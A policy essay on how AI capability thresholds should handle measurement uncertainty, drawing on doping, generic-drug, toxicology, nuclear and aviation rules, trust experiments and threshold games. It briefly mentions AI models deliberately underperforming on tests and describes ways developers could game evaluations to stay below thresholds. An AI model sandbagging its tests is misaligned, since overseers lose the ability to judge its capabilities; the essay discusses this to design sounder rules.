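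If better instruments reduced the uncertainty to 5% and the factor stayed the same, the manufacturer could aim for about 111 milligrams. Better measurement would then lead to dirtier cars, because the manufacturer would need less of the allowance to cover instrument error. The allowance therefore has to shrink as instruments improve. The extra pollution from designing to the working limit adds up over a large number of cars, even though random measurement errors roughly cancel out.

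Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which restrict polluting cars, challenged the conformity factors in court. In December 2018, the EU's General Court ruled in their favour because the Commission had no power to weaken a limit that the European Parliament and the member states had set. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022, the Court of Justice overturned the judgment. It held that the cities could not bring the case because the rule did not directly affect their powers over traffic. It did not decide whether the conformity factors were lawful.

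The question could come up again under the AI Act. Legislators set the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while the Commission's guidelines added the 30% margin. The margin is uncontroversial as a standard for how carefully providers must estimate. But if the Commission treated it as permission to train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP without notifying anybody, critics could object that it had changed the threshold. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold through a formal procedure, but not in guidelines.

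### Generic drugs

To sell a generic drug, a company must show that the body absorbs it much as it absorbs the original. Volunteers usually take both versions at different times, and researchers compare the total amount absorbed and the peak concentration in the blood. For each measure, the whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original must lie between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical for ratios, because 80% is 1/1.25. Requiring the whole interval to fit means the company must show with 95% confidence that absorption isn't too low, and separately with 95% confidence that it isn't too high.

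Suppose a study of 24 volunteers finds that a generic delivers 95% as much of the drug as the original. If absorption in the same person typically varies by 20% from one occasion to the next, the 90% interval is about 86% to 105%, and the drug passes. If it varies by 40%, the interval is about 78% to 115%, and the drug fails. With the same 40% variation and the same best estimate, a study of 30 volunteers would give an interval of about 80.2% to 112.5%, and the drug would just pass.

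A small or noisy study counts against the product, so the manufacturer bears the risk of uncertain results. The rule also prevents the common mistake of concluding that two things are the same because a study found no significant difference. A very small study would rarely find one, even if the two differed.

The eight-week biology trial described earlier shows how hard this standard would be to meet for AI. The 90% interval for the ratio between its two groups' success rates is about 0.3 to 2.2, which is far too wide to show that AI made no difference. If a regulator required the upper end to be below 1.25, and both groups had the same success rate of 6.6%, the trial would have needed more than 1,500 people in each group, about twenty times as many as it had. Drug companies need only a few dozen volunteers because each person takes both drugs and absorbs a measurable amount, whereas each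 person in the biology trial was in only one group and nearly all of them failed.

A fixed formula doesn't protect regulators against false data. In 2015, the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending about 700 generic products because staff at an Indian research company had manipulated heart recordings in studies that supported their approval. The agency had no proof that the drugs were harmful or ineffective, but it could no longer rely on the studies, so the manufacturers had to provide other evidence. AI developers that run their own capability tests would also need inspections.

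### Toxic substances and marine mammals

Toxicologists used to base many safety limits on the highest dose at which a study found no statistically significant harm. Smaller studies tended to produce looser limits because they were more likely to miss real harm. Suppose a dose makes 20% of animals ill and none fall ill without it. A study with ten animals in each group would typically find two ill animals against none, which is not significant, so the dose would count as harmless. A study with 50 in each group would typically find ten against none, which is clearly significant.

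The benchmark dose method reverses this. Researchers fit a curve to the results and estimate the dose that causes a chosen amount of harm, such as illness in an extra 10% of animals. They then take the lower confidence bound on that dose. Regulators divide the bound by safety factors, commonly 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people.

Suppose the best estimate of the benchmark dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and the lower bound is 4. Dividing the lower bound by 100 gives a safe daily dose of 0.04. With four times as many animals, the uncertainty would halve on a logarithmic scale. If the best estimate stayed the same, the lower bound would rise to about 6.3 and the safe dose to 0.063. Uncertainty therefore means a stricter limit for companies that make or use the substance, and a larger study can reduce that uncertainty.

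Regulators still have to choose which harm to measure, whatever statistical method they use. In 2023, the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, by a factor of 20,000. Germany's risk assessment institute arrived at an intake 1,000 times as high as the new European one, a difference too large for any confidence bound to have covered. The two agencies disagreed largely about whether a change in the immune cells of mice reliably indicated harm to people.

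US law applies the same principle to whales, dolphins and seals that die in fishing gear. For each population, government scientists calculate how many animals people could kill each year while still letting the population reach or stay at a healthy size. The limit is the product of three numbers:

limit = 20th percentile of the population estimate × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor

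The recovery factor is between 0.1 and 1, and is lower for populations in greater danger. Suppose scientists estimate a population of 1,000 animals, with a maximum growth rate of 4% a year and a recovery factor of 0.5. Half the maximum growth rate times the recovery factor is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01.

The 20th percentile depends on the survey's coefficient of variation (CV), which is its standard error as a share of the estimate. With the bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the percentile is the estimate divided by exp(0.842 × √ln(1 + CV²)). A CV of 0.5 gives about 672 animals and a limit of 6.7 deaths a year, while a CV of 0.2 gives about 846 animals and a limit of 8.5. The more precise survey raises the limit by about a quarter, although the estimated population is the same.

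The scientists who designed the rule chose the 20th percentile by simulating populations over many decades, including cases where the surveys were biased, and looking for a percentile at which nearly all the populations recovered or stayed healthy. AI companies have not justified their safety margins in this way. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, for example, came partly from rough predictions.

The formula is stricter than its enforcement. When deaths exceed the limit, the government convenes fishermen, scientists and conservationists to plan how to reduce them, but fishing doesn't automatically stop. The North Atlantic right whale is so rare that its limit is below one death a year, and people have been killing more than that. Congress nonetheless voted in December 2022 to protect the lobster fishery from stricter whale rules until the end of 2028, which it could do without disputing the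 calculation.

### Nuclear plants and aircraft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't treat its risk guidelines as sharp limits. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies when a plant's owner wants to make a change that could affect safety, such as testing a pump less often. The Commission counts an increase in the frequency of core damage as very small if it is less than one in a million per year. It will consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 per year if the plant's total frequency is below one in 10,000 per year, and it normally rejects larger increases.

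The owner compares the mean of its risk estimate with these guidelines. As in the warehouse example, the mean rises with the uncertainty, even if the median stays the same. Suppose the median increase is 0.4 in a million. If the 95th percentile is three times the median, the mean is about 0.5 in a million, well within the smallest category. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the mean is about 1.07 in a million, just outside that category, and the owner faces more questions.

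The guide also requires an analysis of uncertainties that the mean may not capture, such as whether the risk model leaves something out. Regulators look more closely as the estimate approaches a boundary. They also consider whether the plant would still have several layers of protection. An error of a few per cent in the estimate therefore changes how much scrutiny the owner gets but doesn't decide the case. The drawback is that this would make it hard for an outsider to prove a decision wrong.

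Koessler and colleagues cite a much sharper limit for catastrophic failures in aviation, one in a billion per flight-hour. No manufacturer could demonstrate compliance by test flights alone. To be 95% sure that the rate was low enough, it would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock more than 340 years.

Engineers therefore calculate the figure from the failure rates of components. If a plane needs at least one of two systems, and each fails 3 times in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 0.9 in a billion, provided the failures are independent. But if 1 in 100 failures disables both systems, the chance rises to about 300 in a billion. The limit has no uncertainty range, so its credibility depends on good component data and on finding the causes that can disable both systems. Aviation rules also forbid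 designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, so safety does not depend on the calculation alone.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five used both firm requirements for unacceptable events and probability estimates.

Even so, a company can avoid a strict limit by classifying a failure as less serious. Boeing wrongly rated a malfunction of MCAS, a flight-control system on its 737 MAX, as less than catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and its malfunctions contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

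### When a range is enforceable

The doping, generic drug and marine mammal rules each specify what to measure, how to calculate the uncertainty and which bound or confidence level to use. WADA also specifies how to round. As a result, two competent people with the same data will get almost the same answer, and a laboratory or company that doesn't like it can't choose a different method after seeing the data. Fixing the method in advance makes a range enforceable, and it matters more than how wide the range is.

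The nuclear guide is a partial exception because it requires an uncertainty analysis but leaves more to the regulator's judgement. This works tolerably well because the regulator has its own experts and can refuse permission. A company applying its own policy has no such check. The EU AI Code's safety margin is weaker in this respect than any of the six schemes, because the company both chooses the margin's size and judges whether the model meets it.

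When the rules fix the calculation, disputes tend to shift to hard questions about the facts. In the cases above, people argued about a cyclist's metabolism, a research company's honesty, the meaning of a change in mouse cells and the seriousness of a software failure. Without a fixed method, they would also have argued about statistics, and the side with more experts would have had an advantage.

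In AI, these methods would be simplest to apply to training compute. A regulator could specify which operations count, the largest acceptable uncertainty and the resulting decision limit, much as WADA does. A test of how much a model helps novices could follow the generic drug rule, with a stated population, task and confidence interval.

### What does not carry over to AI

OIML's methods apply to a single quantity that has, for practical purposes, one true value, such as the salbutamol concentration in a bottle of urine. An AI model's biological capability does not clearly meet this condition, because it depends on the task, the prompt, the tools and the user. A policy can define a narrower quantity, such as the pass rate on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. But the link between that pass rate and danger then needs to be justified, much as WADA has to justify the link between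 urine concentration and dose.

Repeated measurement also helps less in AI testing. A laboratory can measure a sample three times and keep part of it for a later check. OIML's calculations assume that the tester has already corrected all known systematic errors. AI testers can't correct for the elicitation gap or deliberate underperformance, however often they rerun the model.

AI models also change more easily after testing than pills or aircraft do. The recipe for a generic pill stays the same after approval, and an aircraft manufacturer needs permission to change a design significantly. An AI model can become more capable after its test, without any change to its parameters, if someone gives it better tools or more computing power for each answer. A guard band based on the test's measurement error would not cover such gains.

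AI developers also can't avoid doubtful cases the way a manufacturer can. OIML points out that wrong decisions are rare when a production process seldom makes items close to the limit. A factory making 10-millimetre bolts can improve its machines until almost every bolt is well within tolerance. But AI developers try to make each model more capable than the last, so unless capability jumps suddenly, some model will be close to the threshold. The models just before and after it will be nearly as hard to classify.

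AI probably differs most from these fields in its lack of accident records. Touzet and colleagues note that there is little historical data on AI and that outsiders have limited access to the models. Developers also have no blueprint for predicting how a model will behave, because training sets its parameters automatically. They therefore can't calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure from the known failure rates of a model's parts, the way aircraft engineers do. Participants in the OECD discussions added that frontier models are new, constantly changing and usable for almost anything.

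Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it, which is fair, since regulators did not wait for a long series of meltdowns. But nuclear engineers could build their estimates from records of how often ordinary pumps, valves and pipes failed. The closest equivalents in AI are records of how often classifiers miss dangerous requests, how often monitoring misses a model's improper actions, and how often attackers complete particular steps of a cyberattack. Developers could collect such records now, and pool them as airlines and nuclear operators do, well before anybody can give a credible probability of catastrophe.

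## How people respond to ranges and uncertain limits

A rule published with its uncertainty could fail if people trust it less, or if they treat the uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. In experiments, publishing a numerical range has reduced trust only slightly or not at all. Uncertainty about where a shared danger begins has been much more harmful, because it can destroy cooperation even among people who would all be better off avoiding the danger.

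### What experts want from a threshold

Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Of the 379 they invited, 166 answered at least some of the questions. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (an average of 1.56). They also agreed that governments should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46) and that thresholds should account for uncertainties (1.38).

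Respondents were less keen on thresholds expressed as numbers or numerical ranges (0.62), and 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed with that statement, the largest neutral share in the survey. This lower support fits poorly with the demand for verification, since without numbers outsiders can hardly verify whether a model "significantly helps" someone. But the statement combined single numbers with ranges, so the answers don't show which of the two respondents would prefer. The statement about uncertainties gave safety margins as its example, so someone who agreed with it may have wanted a stricter number, not a published range.

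Respondents also rated the statement that risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict decision rule, such as a ban on releasing any model above a risk threshold. Their average response was 0.00. They agreed much more strongly that a company should examine a model above the threshold further before releasing it (1.49). They seem to have found uncertain estimates good enough to trigger more testing, but had no common view on whether the estimates could justify a ban.

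A public consultation with 45 participants produced similar disagreement about compute thresholds. One participant praised "a single, clear, and objective metric", while another warned that a number set too high would be "a decorative measure".

The survey is a weak guide to what experts think. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's network, nearly a third of the respondents who gave a country lived in the United States, and only 116 people finished. The questionnaire had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea. Respondents from the private sector slightly opposed using compute thresholds to select models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents tended to favour it (0.79), so a different mix of respondents would have changed some of the averages. The survey also took place before Anthropic and OpenAI began announcing that they could not rule out that a model had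 crossed a threshold.

### What a range does to trust

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first experiment, some participants read that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw no range but read that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

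Across the online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and adding the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. A randomly chosen person who saw the range would have about a 46% chance of trusting the number more than a randomly chosen person who saw only the number. For someone who read the vague sentence, the chance would be about 35%. Trust in the people who produced the number fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the vague sentence and by a negligible 0.03 with the range.

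A company that writes "our estimates are uncertain" may well lose more trust than one that publishes a range, although the range gives readers more information. A small loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because people who had assumed it was exact should rely on it a little less.

Participants found the number about as uncertain when researchers halved or doubled the width of the range, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. Adding only the word "estimated" had no visible effect on how uncertain the number seemed. A regulator that publishes a range should therefore also explain whether it is wide enough to affect the decision.

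On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw a rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% thought the figure was less certain than those who saw only 3.9% did, but the range had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence significantly reduced trust in the source. In a second study, some participants read a forecast of about 591 deaths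 a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. This wide range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source. That is encouraging for AI risk estimates, which are also partly forecasts.

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, with no significant result in 23 of the studies. They warn that most of the studies used fictitious communicators, whereas people already have opinions about Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers also differ in ways the averages don't show. In studies cited in the 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

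Disagreement among experts seems to reduce trust more than a range does. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, while disagreement among experts lowered it by 0.12. Publishing each expert's estimate of AI harm alongside the combined figure could therefore slightly reduce trust, but readers who never see the disagreement will trust the combined figure more than they should.

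Admitting uncertainty early can also protect trust later. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, describes an online experiment with 800 people in which an invented health authority announced that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, and new evidence then showed the announcement was wrong. Participants lost less trust in the authority if it had admitted uncertainty at the start, and explaining the reasons for the uncertainty did not appear to harm trust, according to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024). AI companies risk losing trust in a similar way when they clear a model that may later prove to have crossed the threshold.

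### From trust to action

People may trust a statement of uncertainty and still be less willing to act because of it. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports trials in which participants were given information about whether wearing glasses helps protect against COVID-19. They were less likely to say they would wear glasses if the information included a margin of error or a statement about how uncertain the evidence was. That is a sensible response to weak evidence, but it suggests a company may put less effort into a voluntary safeguard once it learns the safeguard might be unnecessary.

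People may trust a statement of uncertainty more when it comes with a recommended action. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a Canadian study in which experts disagreed about a fictitious microbe in tap water. Participants trusted the government marginally more when it called the microbe a potential risk and recommended precautions. The "cannot rule out" standard similarly pairs uncertainty with a response.

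Both studies concern voluntary precautions, with no fine for ignoring the advice, so they provide hardly any evidence about whether a company would obey a legal limit that came with a range.

### A shared loss with an uncertain trigger

Uncertainty has a much larger effect when several parties must make sacrifices to avoid a common danger. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 German students into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to play with, plus €20 to cover losses. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, players announced a nonbinding target for the group and a nonbinding pledge of their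 own.

When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one person contributed far less than they had pledged. When players knew the threshold but not the damage, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, no group contributed enough to be sure of avoiding the loss. Only one reduced the probability of the loss at all, from 100% to 93%.

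The payoffs explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players contribute 15 chips each. The last player can avoid losing €15 by also contributing 15 chips, which cost €6 and return €0.75, for a net cost of €5.25. Uncertainty about the damage hardly matters, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is greater than €5.25.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no single player's chips are decisive. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the probability of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it. With the €0.05 return, the chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group. An expensive chip costs €1, so buying one benefits the group but leaves the buyer worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by not buying expensive chips, but all of them end up worse off if nobody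 buys them.

### How narrow the range has to be

The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the range is w chips wide, one more chip reduces a player's expected loss by €15/w. An expensive chip has a net cost of €0.95, so it is worth buying only if the range is at most about 15.8 chips wide (15/0.95).

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction by running the game with narrower ranges. The table combines these results with those from 2012.

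| Threshold (chips) | Damage | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
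| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

Behaviour changed sharply between a range 10 chips wide and one 20 chips wide, as the theory predicts. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised the average contribution from 77 to 117, but no group reached 140, the lowest possible threshold in that narrower range. Better research on where AI becomes dangerous may likewise do little for cooperation until the remaining uncertainty is quite small.

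Other experiments find that an uncertain threshold harms cooperation. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and groups had the most trouble when they didn't even know how likely each possible value was. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites conflicting results on whether knowing these probabilities helps. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites a finding that an uncertain threshold is still better than none. A warning such as "somewhere above this level, models may become very dangerous" may therefore encourage some restraint, but probably not enough.

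### A clear trigger inside the uncertain zone

The students did not know where the danger began, and no rule specified how much each of them had to contribute. A regulator can set such a rule without finding out where the danger begins. Suppose the threshold could still be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, but anyone who contributed fewer than 20 had to pay a fine of €11. Contributing 20 chips instead of none costs a player at most €10 after the €0.05 returns, so every player would do best to contribute all 20, whatever the others did. The group would then reach 200 chips and be safe wherever the threshold was.

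This version is hypothetical and assumes the fine is certain. It also shows that a clear trigger can be set in the wrong place. If the rule required only 15 chips each, everyone could obey it and the group would still face a 50% chance of disaster.

A known threshold needs less enforcement because anyone whose shortfall would cause the loss would also suffer from it. As Barrett puts it in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement". When the threshold is uncertain, people have to create the penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that don't take part. A country can work out what it would lose from those restrictions without knowing how much damage the ozone layer can take.

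The EU's compute threshold is a trigger of this kind, but the companies' verbal thresholds are not, because competitors can't easily tell whether a company has broken a promise or only interpreted the wording differently.

### Companies and regulators are not students

AI developers' expertise probably wouldn't prevent the same collapse in cooperation. The students answered control questions about the rules and seem to have understood the probabilities. They held back contributions because doing so raised their own payoffs. Players who cared only about their own payoff and calculated it perfectly might have cooperated even less, because the theory predicts that they would contribute nothing in the games where cooperation failed.

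Leading AI developers may find it easier to cooperate than the students did. The students played for money only once and anonymously, while the few leading developers deal with the same competitors and regulators every year and can respond when one of them breaks a promise. However, a company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. The game didn't include this competition, so in this respect cooperation may be harder than the game suggests.

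A very large danger could make restraint worthwhile despite great uncertainty. If each student had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, ranges up to about 105 chips wide could have supported cooperation, including the one from 100 to 200. But the calculation uses the loss that each player expects to bear, so a company that expects others to bear most of the harm has less reason to hold back than the total damage would suggest.

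The trust experiments resemble the relationship between a developer and its regulator even less. Most of them measured how members of the public reacted to a short text, often from a source with no obvious interest in the number. Respondents to the threshold survey strongly agreed that AI companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44), so a regulator should ask for the data behind a range whether or not it trusts the company. It can also compare the company's ranges with later results. If a company's 90% ranges were accurate and their errors independent, there would be only about a 1% chance that four or more out of ten missed the true value.

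## When a range makes a better rule than a single number

A range usually describes a test result more accurately than a single number does. Whether it also makes a better rule depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be and on what a regulator could prove.

### Certainty that the evidence cannot support

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) criticises policy analysts for "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on limited data and unsupported assumptions. Analysts may repeat a figure that everyone accepts but may be false, or choose assumptions that produce the conclusion they want. Two camps may also make contradictory predictions with equal confidence because they start from different assumptions. Manski blames incentives, since scientists get credit for strong findings and the public wants simple answers.

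When data is missing, an exact figure can depend on a hidden assumption. Suppose a capability threshold is a 40% pass rate. A model attempts 200 tasks, the software crashes on 20 of them, and the model passes 70 of the other 180. Testers who ignore the crashes get a pass rate of 39%, just below the threshold. But that assumes the model would have done equally well on the 20 crashed tasks. Without that assumption, it could have passed anywhere from none to all of them, so its pass rate on the full set could be anywhere from 35% to 45%. Running more tasks won't narrow this range if a tenth of them keep crashing. Stronger assumptions give more exact conclusions but make them less credible, which Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

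The usual reply is that a legal limit is a decision and doesn't have to describe nature. A speed limit of 100 km/h doesn't imply that 101 is dangerous. Manski's own theory partly supports this, since it lets a planner take several conflicting hypotheses seriously and still choose one action. He also accepts, in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, that certitude may have some appeal "in certain limited contexts". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as pragmatic compromises, because most risks vary continuously and regulators need something they can measure.

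The reply holds for the limit itself but not for factual claims about it. A legislature can choose 10²⁶ FLOP without implying that danger begins there, but an official who defended the number as the point where catastrophe becomes possible would be claiming too much. A company that announces its model is below a threshold is also making a factual claim and should publish how sure it is.

### How likely a crossing should be before safeguards are due

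Statistical convention is a poor guide to how sure a regulator needs to be. Medical trials usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference between two treatments and a 10–20% chance of missing a real one. Manski objects that the theory of hypothesis testing doesn't justify these figures or account for how much harm each mistake does.

A trigger can instead be based on costs. Suppose a model that is over the threshold adds a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, which is an expected harm of $100 million a year. Each year, classifiers would prevent $60 million of that harm and cost $3 million. Adding them needlessly costs C = $3 million. Leaving them out when the model needs them costs L = $57 million, which is the $60 million in harm to the public minus the $3 million the company saves.

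If p is the exceedance probability, adding the classifiers has an expected cost of (1 − p)C from acting needlessly. Leaving them out has an expected cost of pL. Adding them is better when

pL > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (C + L).

In this example, L is 19 times C, so the trigger is 3/60, or 5%.

Weather forecasters use the same rule but count costs and losses differently. *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to Ångström in 1922. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* compares the full cost of protection with the full loss, so someone whose protection costs a tenth of the loss should act when the forecast probability exceeds 10%. For the classifiers, this method divides $3 million by $60 million and again gives 5%. The two versions agree only if L excludes the cost of protection, as it does here.

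More expensive safeguards need a higher trigger. If delaying the model's release would cost another $30 million and prevent the remaining $40 million of expected harm, the trigger for a delay would be 30/40, or 75%. A model with an exceedance probability of 16% should then get classifiers but not a delay.

Every decision rule implies a view about how bad it is to miss needed safeguards compared with adding needless ones. If errors follow a bell curve, a regulator who acts when the upper end of a 95% range passes the limit is acting on a 2.5% chance that the true value is over the limit. That makes sense if missing safeguards are 39 times as bad as needless ones. Acting on the best estimate makes sense if the two mistakes are equally bad, and waiting for the lower end to pass makes sense only if needless safeguards are 39 times as bad. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 at a probability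 of very roughly 36% and cleared Sonnet 4 at about 5%. If those figures had been its only evidence, its decisions would have implied that missing safeguards were between 2 and 19 times as bad as needless ones, which seems low for a threshold on weapons of mass destruction.

The rule's main weakness is that L depends on an estimate of harm. If the yearly chance of disaster could be ten times higher or lower than estimated, the right trigger for the classifiers could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. Smaller errors matter much less. Suppose the right trigger is 5%, the regulator sets it at 10%, and a model has an exceedance probability of 8%. The model would go without classifiers at an expected cost of $4.8 million, which is $1.8 million more than the $3 million cost of adding them. At a probability of 50%, leaving out classifiers would have an expected cost $27 million higher than adding them.

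The right trigger also depends on whose losses count. A company that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would save itself $6 million with classifiers that cost $3 million, so it would set the trigger at 50%. That is a strong reason for a legislature or regulator to set the trigger, even if the company makes the measurements.

### When experts dispute the probability

When two experts estimate 1% and 20%, as in the earlier example, the ordinary average is above the 5% trigger and the geometric mean is just below it. A regulator who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average, because expected harm rises in proportion to the probability. The rule has to specify the formula in advance, because otherwise whoever chooses it later can determine whether the trigger is met.

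A regulator may also have no credible basis for weighting the experts. Manski describes two criteria for such cases. Under maximin, the regulator chooses the action with the best worst case. Under minimax regret, the regulator calculates how far each action falls short of the best action for each possible probability, then chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Maximin and minimax regret can give different answers. Suppose credible estimates of the probability run from 0.5% to 8%, and classifiers cost $3 million whatever the probability. Leaving them out would allow expected harm of $0.3 million to $4.8 million that they could have prevented. Maximin favours adding them because $3 million is less than the worst-case loss of $4.8 million. Minimax regret favours leaving them out, because adding them costs $2.7 million more than leaving them out if the probability is really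 0.5%, while leaving them out costs only $1.8 million more than adding them if it is really 8%. In general, maximin compares the top of the range with the 5% trigger, while minimax regret compares the midpoint (here 4.25%) with it.

Both criteria give a lot of influence to whoever supplies the highest estimate. An optimist who lowers the bottom of this range from 0.5% to zero hardly moves the midpoint, but a pessimist who raises the top to 60% moves it above 30%. A regulator would need a rule about which estimates count as credible, such as a requirement that each expert publish a step-by-step argument that others can check. Even then, the range would include only the possibilities somebody thought of.

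Manski shows that when a planner can treat people differently, minimax regret splits them between the options. With the figures above, it would apply classifiers to 40% of the model's use. Splitting can be reasonable for patients, who don't choose a treatment to do harm, but attackers would look for the unprotected 60%. Splitting could work for AI only if the company could reliably put its most trusted customers in the unprotected group.

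### What developers gain from knowing more or less

Now suppose the threshold is a score of 50, and a model scores 46 with a standard error of 4. Its exceedance probability is about 16%. If duties begin when the one-sided 95% upper bound passes 50, the developer has to add safeguards, because the bound is 52.6. With four times as many independent tasks, the standard error would fall to 2. If the score stayed at 46, the bound would be 49.3 and the developer would no longer have to add them. The rule therefore gives the developer a good reason to pay for a more precise test.

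A developer could narrow its published range by overstating its test's precision instead of improving the test. Treating related tasks as independent or leaving out the graders' mistakes could easily halve the reported standard error. A regulator who sees only the published range couldn't tell the difference.

A lower-bound rule more directly rewards developers for knowing less about their models. If a model scores 58 with a standard error of 4, the lower bound is 51.4 and the duty applies. If the developer runs only a quarter of the tasks and the score stays at 58, the standard error doubles, the bound falls to 44.8 and the duty no longer applies. The developer then saves money on both testing and compliance.

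Even a rule based on the upper end of a range can favor developers who know less, if the range doesn't account for what they don't know. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped every run at 10 million tokens could truthfully have reported no successes, and more runs at that limit would only have narrowed the range around zero.

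Developers can also choose what to compare a model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies often measure the risk a model adds to a baseline, but use different baselines. If 30% of people succeed with a new model, 20% with the internet and 27% with a rival's model, the new model raises success by half compared with the internet and by a ninth compared with the rival's model.

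Repeated testing creates another loophole. Suppose a regulator clears any model that scores below 43.4, and a model's true score is 50. If the test has a standard error of 4, the model has a 5% chance of being cleared on one test. A developer that ran five independent tests and reported only the lowest score would have a 23% chance of getting it cleared.

Before testing starts, the rule should therefore fix the tasks, token budget, baseline and method of calculating the range. Developers should also register each test in advance and report them all. They could still run other tests, but they couldn't replace the official result with a better one.

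### Who calculates the range

An outside tester has less to gain from a low score than the developer does, but needs access to the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of an Anthropic risk report that relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, which allowed it to question the company's reasoning but not to independently recreate the whole estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. This would help a good deal, particularly if the evaluators could publish a range that Anthropic disagreed with.

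An independent tester who expected blame only for missing a dangerous model would tend to report too wide a range, since somebody else would pay for needless safeguards. Scoring the forecasts later could discourage both kinds of exaggeration. Palmer and Richardson suggest checking, after a season of forecasts, how valuable they were for making decisions, compared with benchmarks that include a hypothetical perfect forecast.

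An AI developer might state the probability that outside testers will get the model above 50 within six months. A common scoring method sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the model crosses 50 and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes. A developer that believed the probability was 20% but reported just under 5% would raise its expected penalty by 0.15², or about 2.25% of the maximum. If the false report saved it $3 million on classifiers, the maximum penalty would have to exceed about $133 million for the report to cost more than it saved.

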